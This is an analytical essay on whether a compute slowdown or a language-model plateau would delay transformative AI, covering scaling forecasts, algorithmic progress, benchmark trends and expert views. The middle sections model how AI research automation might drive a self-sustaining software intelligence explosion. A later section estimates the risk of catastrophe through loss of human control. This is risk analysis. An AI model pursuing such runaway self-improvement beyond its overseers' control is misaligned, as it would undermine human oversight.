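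The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens at high compute, and it matched the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line (an R² of 0.972). With that curve, week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two. The better fit is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because a more flexible curve will almost always fit a small sample better, but the longer delay shows how sensitive the forecast is to the choice of curve. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a separate forum estimate, forecasts a milder slowdown, with the time horizon at 50% reliability exceeding one month by 2030–2032.

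The trend has sped up since Whitfill and colleagues gathered their data. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only a 2.4-fold increase.

Suppose the best model has a 16-hour horizon and that the horizon doubles every four months. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 14 months at the current pace and 27 months if compute growth halved immediately, a delay of just over a year. At the older seven-month pace, it would take 24 months, or 47 with half the compute growth, a delay of nearly two years.

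If the recent faster pace holds, a developer whose model can complete 16-hour tasks in late 2026 would reach month-long tasks around the beginning of 2028, before most of the slowdown projected for that year. The forecast of a four-year delay for month-long tasks at 50% reliability therefore looks too long. The general rule could still be right, but the slowdown would mainly delay longer tasks and more reliable performance.

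### If compute stopped growing altogether

The second equation also covers the extreme case of a complete halt. With E fixed, dA/dt = k × A^(1−β), where k is a constant. Multiplying both sides by β × A^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β and leaves only a constant on the right:

**d(A^β)/dt = βk, so A^β = A₀^β + βkt**

A₀ is algorithmic efficiency at the moment of the halt. A^β rises linearly with time, so algorithms keep improving, but each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1, the second doubling takes twice as long as the first, and the third takes four times as long.

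The effect on the time horizon depends heavily on β. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.454 and that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of about 2-fold to 37-fold. At that value of γ, lengthening the horizon from 16 to 167 hours requires about 175 times as much effective compute. The table applies these estimates to the 2019–2025 trend. The third row shows the result if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all.

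| Compute | Algorithms | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | Keep improving as before | 2 years |
| Growth halves | Improvement halves with it | 4 years |
| Stops growing | Still improve 3.5-fold a year | 4 years |
| Stops growing | Slow down, with β = 0.5 | 20 years |
| Stops growing | Slow down, with β = 1 | 140 years |

Nobody knows β well enough to treat the last two rows as forecasts. The model also leaves out the compute used to run AI, and therefore any gains from letting models reason for longer. But the range from four years to 140 shows that the length of a complete stall depends mostly on how well algorithms can improve without more compute.

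### How far algorithmic progress depends on scale

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. By this measure, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

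They first trained small networks with and without well-known improvements, and measured how much more compute the networks without them needed to predict text equally well. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

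They then trained networks of several sizes. A leading design for language before the transformer was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between network size and training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, contributed another 3.7-fold at that scale. All the other improvements came to about 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the new rule, whose benefits vary with scale, account for 88% of that gain when it is measured logarithmically.

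If a developer had switched to the transformer in 2017 and never changed its methods again, its advantage over the LSTM would have widened every year as its training runs grew. This would show up as steady algorithmic progress under the usual method of measurement, even though the developer's algorithms had not changed.

In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, researchers need compute to find ideas, whereas Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers need it to get the full benefit of ideas they already have. They add that methods that help only at large scale may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers short of compute could miss them. In either case, a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress.

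The study's main weakness is that it used small networks. The largest had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 reply, accepts that scale probably matters but objects to extending the curves across five orders of magnitude. The study also covers only the period up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of gains.

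Epoch AI's more direct objection is that AI capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most algorithmic gains come from larger training runs. The reply suggests that better training data is a likelier cause. Its author's best guess is that software as a whole, including data, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

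That range is wide enough to include the recent acceleration. If γ is still 0.454, a four-month doubling time would require algorithms and data to improve about 20-fold a year, on top of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. With such progress, a compute slowdown would delay capabilities much less, unless the progress itself depended on growing compute for experiments.

Experiments at a fixed scale suggest much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, data and design improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. But Patel and Han tested small models on fairly easy questions, left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and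 could not detect improvements that matter only in large runs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author says they have no experience training language models, similarly guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than tenfold. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small model that performs about as well as GPT-2 but costs about $73 to train, roughly a six-hundredth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-2 in 2019. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 5 of this saving to better learning algorithms, 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to more efficient use of that hardware. The cost of reproducing an old ability can therefore fall a lot even if the core method improves slowly.

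*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but only about every 13 months with training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the one-time switch to the transformer. Both figures are based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which put the total gain higher. Forethought also cites evidence that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a network for each piece of text, become more valuable at larger scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had treated their benefit as fixed. If this pattern continues, a legal cap on the size of training runs would lose its effect more slowly than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply.

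A compute slowdown would delay the most advanced models, which have new abilities, much more than it would delay more efficient models with existing abilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

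These findings suggest a rough range for the effect of slowing compute growth without halting it. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth from its fivefold pace would slow the growth of time horizons by a little over a quarter. If algorithms depend on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same change would slow that growth by half, or by more if returns diminish. The work on scale dependence supports the upper part of this range, but recent gains without much extra training compute are a good reason not to treat one half as settled.

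The range may not apply to a stall that lasts for many years, because researchers would change what they work on. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve. But past algorithms may have favoured large training runs because developers expected to have more compute each year. Researchers who expected a fixed supply would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

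## Whether automated AI research could continue progress without more compute

The compute-slowdown model in the previous section assumes that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. That assumption could fail once AI systems do the research themselves. These systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more systems or more capable ones, and those would find the next improvements. If this loop accelerated with a fixed stock of chips, it would lead to a software intelligence explosion that a scaling stall would not prevent.

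Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest argument that automated AI research could continue progress without more compute. They start from the moment when AI can do every task of a remote researcher at a leading AI company. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model could then run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 by their estimate. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow at first. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. But the compute needed to run them falls quickly, and Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour would soon cut the doubling time of software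 efficiency from about six months to one or two.

### The condition for acceleration

Each improvement in software adds research labour, but it also uses up an easy idea, so the next improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson measure the balance between these two effects with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many AI researchers would.

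Let S be software capability and R the cumulative research effort. The definition of r means that S = R^r, in suitable units. With fixed chips, the research done each month is proportional to S, so R grows at the rate S/R. Therefore:

**growth rate of S = r × S/R = r × S^(1 − 1/r)**

If r is above 1, meaning each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of capability, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. Growth slows down if r is below 1.

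Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the case below the threshold (r is about 0.6), and one and a half times as many in the case above it (r is about 1.7). The last row extends their example by one step.

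| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, r ≈ 0.6 | Months | Papers needed, r ≈ 1.7 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Above the threshold, though, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the equation gives infinite capability. But in practice r would fall as software approached the limits of what the chips can do. Nobody knows how far those limits are above the capability of the first AI that can automate research.

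Progress below the threshold could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together.

### Estimates of the return

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision between 2012 and 2022 was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of publishing researchers to measure effort. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson think these figures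 leave out gains from sources such as fine-tuning a trained model and building tools around it, which together might raise r by up to a factor of two. They think wholly new capabilities, which the figures also leave out, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is around 1 to 4.

The upward corrections are mostly judgment, and without them the computer-vision range includes values above and below the threshold. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the process in more detail, including the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software and the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. But in the forum version, they acknowledge that both analyses draw heavily on the same historical estimates, so they are not independent evidence that r is above 1.

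A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the periods studied. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether experiments need more chips

In reply to this objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They add that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Researchers could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

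The strength of these replies depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability. But if the laboratory uses the algorithm to train a better frontier model with the same compute, an experiment at a tenth of the frontier's scale takes as much compute as before, so the laboratory can't run any more frontier-scale experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that small tests can mislead, although researchers who test at several sizes can measure such a trend and extrapolate it.

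Economists study this kind of question with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of one limits what the other can achieve. A standard formula for research effort F, with compute K, labour L and a weight γ on compute, is:

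**F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Suppose compute and labour start at 1 with equal weights, and automation then multiplies labour while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 (in between) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |

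Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case implies for the loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with a weight of one third r would have to be above 3. That weight is plausible, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become so much easier to find that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

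They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Comparing compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Another version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a firm can run near the frontier's scale, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

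The same history supports opposite answers depending on which price is used. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the newest models became more expensive. Firms spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like substitution of compute for labor if the relevant price was falling, and like dependence on compute if it was rising.

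The data are not enough to determine which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, both results could be distorted. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that regression's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not a good reason to prefer it.

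Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of models may take months to train. Better algorithms could shorten training, but a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to train faster cannot also use that gain to train a more capable model.

### How much research AI does already

These calculations mostly assume that AI can do all the research. Any tasks that humans still have to do limit how fast research can go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that even with unlimited effective compute, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, here measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of all tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold, and automating 90% at most 100-fold. Partial automation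 could therefore speed up research a great deal, but the loop would stop accelerating unless AI kept taking over the remaining tasks.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far AI research has been automated. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

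The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, from internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures how work is divided between people and AI, not how fast research advances. If people still have to check the results, their checking can limit the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this has already happened with code review at Anthropic.

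Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later, but it concedes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and proposes tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. Staff surveys are an alternative, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, warns that respondents find it hard to give calibrated answers. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

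### Whether the loop was strong enough in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available measurements into one condition for an acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people:

**return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1**

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The historical relation between compute and this score implies that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which makes the last term 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

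They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

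Naam (2026) is more sceptical, judging in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Lower estimates of productivity produce a gap of about this size. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

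The threshold is as uncertain as the productivity gain. If software improves tenfold a year, as the Epoch AI author quoted in the previous section guesses, while research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point. The fourfold gain would then be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the productivity gain from each point to keep rising, so a loop that was too weak in 2026 might later become strong enough.

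An experiment by METR, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, suggests one reason for doubt. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues warn of "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and is then held back by the rest. If training consisted of two steps that cost the same, making one of them 100 times cheaper would cut the total cost by slightly less than half. AI might also accelerate in areas where results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without similar progress elsewhere.

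None of this provides reliable warning. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The evidence from 2026 that AI already contributes to its own development is stronger than the evidence on how that contribution will grow.

### Why the date of a stall matters

If compute stopped growing while people still did the essential research, progress would depend on how much they could achieve with a fixed supply of experiments. If it stopped after AI could do all of that research, the existing chips could supply a vast amount of new labour at once, and the stall would protect much less. This would be true even with returns below the threshold, since with an r of 0.7, progress in the first year could still roughly match the recent pace.

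A later stall would also leave more chips for running automated AI researchers and their experiments. If the stock of chips triples each year, a stall that begins two years later leaves nine times as many. After a financial crash, developers could use the remaining chips for automated research. A government limit could prevent this, but only if it covered research inside the laboratories as well as the size of training runs.

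The date of a stall matters much less if research labour and compute are strong complements. In the example with σ at 0.5, multiplying labour by a million less than doubles research effort, so a stall would still have most of its protective effect after automation. During an early stall, human researchers would go on improving algorithms with the chips they had. If those improvements eventually produced an AI that could do all the research, the loop could begin before the stall ended.

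## The argument that a plateau sharply lowers near-term risk

Suppose that automated research does not start such a loop and that language models plateau, meaning they stop gaining the abilities that matter for catastrophe even if they still improve at other things. Many people would then expect the next decade to be much safer. Their argument requires only that most of the reason for expecting advanced AI soon comes from language models and the money behind them, not that such AI is impossible or would be harmless.

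Recent history supports that premise. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (Lovely, 2025), the introduction to a set of interviews with people who work on AI safety, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalls that people in the field long expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, to take many decades. Most now expect it within about 20 years. This shift followed the success of language models, and no comparable advance in brain scanning or the other routes explains it. If language models stopped short of transformative AI (AI able to change the world as radically as the industrial revolution did), forecasts should move much of the way back, but not all the way, because the chips, researchers and trained models would remain.

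The second part of the argument is about spending. The $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest in 2026 is about 0.6% of the world's annual output. At 70% growth a year, their investment would pass $6 trillion in 2030 and reach about $30 trillion in 2033, roughly a quarter of current world output. Unless AI itself greatly enlarges the economy, this growth has to slow within a few years.

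### Yearly probabilities before and after a stall

A simple model shows why slower growth lowers the yearly chance of transformative AI. Suppose that reaching it takes some unknown amount of effective compute, and that this amount is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next twelve tenfold increases. Then:

**chance of reaching it next year = log₁₀(growth of compute × growth of algorithmic efficiency) / 12**

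With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, the chance is about 10%. If compute growth fell to 1.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the chance would be 5.5%. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would be under 2%.

The table below uses invented probabilities of about this size. Each is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. The last row applies the 20% chance of catastrophe (extinction or permanent loss of human control) from the earlier toy example.

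| | Growth continues | Growth tapers after 2030 | Language models plateau in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Each year, 2028–2030 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Each year, 2031–2036 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Arrival by the end of 2036 | 64% | 46% | 24% |
| Catastrophe by the end of 2036 | 13% | 9% | 5% |

A plateau in 2028 would cut the ten-year risk by more than three fifths. A taper after 2030 would cut it by less, because it would follow several years of fast growth. But if transformative AI had not arrived by 2031, forecasters would have good reason to revise their estimates. The chance of it arriving in the next six years would be 47% with continued growth and 22% with a taper.

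The table's weakest numbers are the 2% and 3% in the last column, which represent everything other than language models. If disappointed developers moved their money and chips to other methods and kept the yearly chance at 6%, arrival by 2036 would be 46% likely, the same as with the taper. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that no replacement would be ready soon.

### Those who infer more time

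Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, defended that premise in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between two invented characters. The sceptic in the debate estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train, and so about 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have. He doubts that a new architecture would close the gap, because it would have to improve data efficiency by more than the move from the LSTM to the transformer did, which took over twenty years.

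The believer in scaling replies that a shortage of data is a strange reason to doubt a method that would work if the internet were larger. The believer adds that models could make their own training data, as long as they are better at judging answers than at producing them. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward that success until it becomes common.

Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right and nothing resembling a language model would get there. On these figures, the yearly chance of AGI eventually falls even if nobody observes a stall. If the 70% were spread evenly over the 17 years to 2040 and 2035 ended without AGI, the probability that the sceptic was right would have risen from 30% to about 59%.

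In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel named a different obstacle, that language models do not learn on the job as human employees do. He also argued that the yearly chance of AGI would drop steeply after this decade, because compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate and later progress would have to come mostly from algorithms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the cautionary forecast *AI 2027*, also expects progress to taper if radical automation does not come this decade. Few people worry more about AI than he does, so someone can expect a slowdown after 2030 and still be very concerned about the years before it. He thinks a taper would provide more time, and he would still want governments to use that time.

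### Those who infer low risk

Others think the risk of losing control to AI is low overall, but a plateau is seldom their only reason. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has long held that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but he expects other designs to reach it. He is confident about safety because he believes engineers will be able to build suitable objectives and guardrails into those designs.

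The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that there was virtually no chance of scaling alone leading to AGI. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is reassuring mainly because they expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, as they adopted electricity, and to keep control of it by ordinary means such as audits and limits on what a system may do. If they are right, the risk would be low even without a plateau. Otherwise, a plateau would give people more time but would not make the technology controllable.

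Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of scaling, argues that networks trained by prediction lack reliable reasoning and explicit models of the world, and that more compute will not provide them. But he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has warned that unreliable AI in wide use can be dangerous even if it is not generally intelligent.

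In the formula from the first section, evidence of a plateau lowers the probability that advanced AI arrives by one route before a given date. A plateau may only delay the danger, so anyone who concludes that risk is low over the century must also argue that the other routes are unlikely or that advanced AI would be safe when it arrived.

### What researchers think of scaling

The most widely quoted evidence that researchers expect a plateau is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, for its 2025 report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

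This is good evidence that doubts about scaling are common among researchers, but weak evidence about near-term risk. The question gave no date and did not cover other methods. A researcher who expected AGI by 2035 from language models plus one new idea could have answered "very unlikely". Some respondents may have taken "current AI approaches" to mean larger pre-training runs, while others may have included reinforcement learning and agents. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered before most of the gains of 2025 and 2026.

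A more recent judgment comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for the third report, published on 10 November 2026. The first of the panel's takeaways listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling powered the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for frontier models costs too much, and that further progress will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for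 longer.

The panel is less pessimistic than that headline. Giving models more time to reason also uses compute, so part of what the panel describes is a shift in scaling from training to use. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, and it thinks that risks once seen as science fiction are now emerging. The panel's economic finding helps the plateau argument most. It found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". If that does not change, investors have less reason to fund further scaling.

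Panels like this one have underestimated AI progress before. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, lists among his topics why insiders in 2021 underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The same institute's annual survey, the *2026 AI Index Report*, had concluded in April that AI capability "is not plateauing" and was accelerating. That finding about results is consistent with the AI100 panel's warning about inputs, because capability can keep rising for some time after inputs become harder to obtain.

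### GPT-5 and the plateau that did not follow

The plateau argument had its most public test in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared it to a PhD-level expert in every topic, and many people expected a large step towards AGI. GPT-5 achieved the best scores on several benchmarks. But the launch had technical bugs, OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models and then reversed the decision, and many users found the new model worse in everyday use.

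David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump administration, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser in the administration, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the year, but they did not think this undermined their case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner thought that AGI arriving at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem now. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time." Kokotajlo, by contrast, called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse. People may waste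 the extra time if politicians treat a delay as a refutation of the case for concern.

The interviewees can fairly say that their argument never depended on a date, and its history confirms this. But their longer timelines should have lowered their estimates of near-term risk. Sacks and Krishnan were right to that extent, though one disappointing product could justify only a small reduction.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of what a much larger training run would achieve. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company was getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from a larger pre-training run.

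Later models did not plateau. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes at 50% reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, reached about 12 hours, more than three times as long. Patel's sceptic had made a similar mistake in December 2023, seeing a sign of a plateau in Google's Gemini Ultra because it scored about the same as GPT-4 with nearly five times the compute. The believer's explanation, that Google had not yet caught up with OpenAI's algorithms, looks better in hindsight. A single release is weak evidence about the limits of a method because it reflects one company's choices and skill.

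### Indicators of progress in late 2026

Three measures are especially relevant to whether language models had reached a plateau by the autumn of 2026. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress on the index had not slowed.

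ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the sceptics have in mind. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among frontier models at the test's launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Given these later scores, the March result is not proof that language models cannot adapt to new problems.

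METR's time horizon measurements can no longer settle whether AI progress has plateaued. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore could not confidently distinguish a plateau at 20 hours from a jump to 100.

### Why benchmark gains do not settle the question

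Most sceptics claim that language models lack some ability needed for transformative AI. Rising scores don't refute this, because a model can improve on every available test without acquiring that ability. They would refute only the broader claim that language models have stopped improving. As an example of how uneven abilities can be, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a leading model could read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

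Even a very large gain on a test can be hard to interpret, as with SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. In 2023 Patel's sceptic cited GPT-4's score of 1.7% and Claude 2's 4.8% as evidence that language models cannot integrate complex information over long tasks. By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the problems, were near 100%. This rise does not clearly refute the sceptic. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems they still failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The software that agents now write shows that their coding has improved, but we cannot tell from the score how much of the improvement comes from a general ability to handle long tasks. Faulty questions are also common in other tests, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report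 2026* gives error rates of up to 42% on widely used ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 results raise a different difficulty. The 62.7% score came from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed. This could mean that the model lacks a good memory of its own, or that the lack no longer matters because software can supply one. The second reading is more relevant to the risk argument, because what a system can do depends on the model and its software together. It is unclear whether the same software would help as much in a job that lasts for months.

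Records of real work avoid some of these problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task AI could complete in OpenAI's own work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

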